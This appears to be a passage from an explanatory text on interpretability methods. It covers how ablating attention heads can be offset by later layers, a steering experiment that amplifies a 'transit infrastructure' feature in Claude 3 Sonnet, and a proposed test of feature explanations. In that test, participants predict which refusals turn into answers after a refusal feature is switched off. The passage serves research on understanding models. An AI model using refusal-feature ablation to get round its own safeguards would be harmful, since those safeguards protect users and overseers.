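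Interventions test causes more directly than predictions do, which is why the refusal study includes one, but they can be hard to interpret on their own. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers switch off one of a language model's attention heads (parts that move information between words), later parts can partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. Switching off an important head may therefore have only a small effect.

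A large effect can mislead too. Ronge and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers raised a "transit infrastructure" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its normal maximum. When asked how to get to a nearby grocery store, the model then answered "Walk across the bridge" instead of "Walk". Since the feature is never that active in normal use, the experiment doesn't show what the feature does at normal levels.

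A single test can also combine prediction and intervention. Participants given an explanation of a feature could predict what the model will do after researchers switch that feature off, and a control group could make the same predictions without the explanation. For the refusal feature, participants would predict which refusals will turn into answers. To do this well, they would need to know both when the feature is active and what it does.
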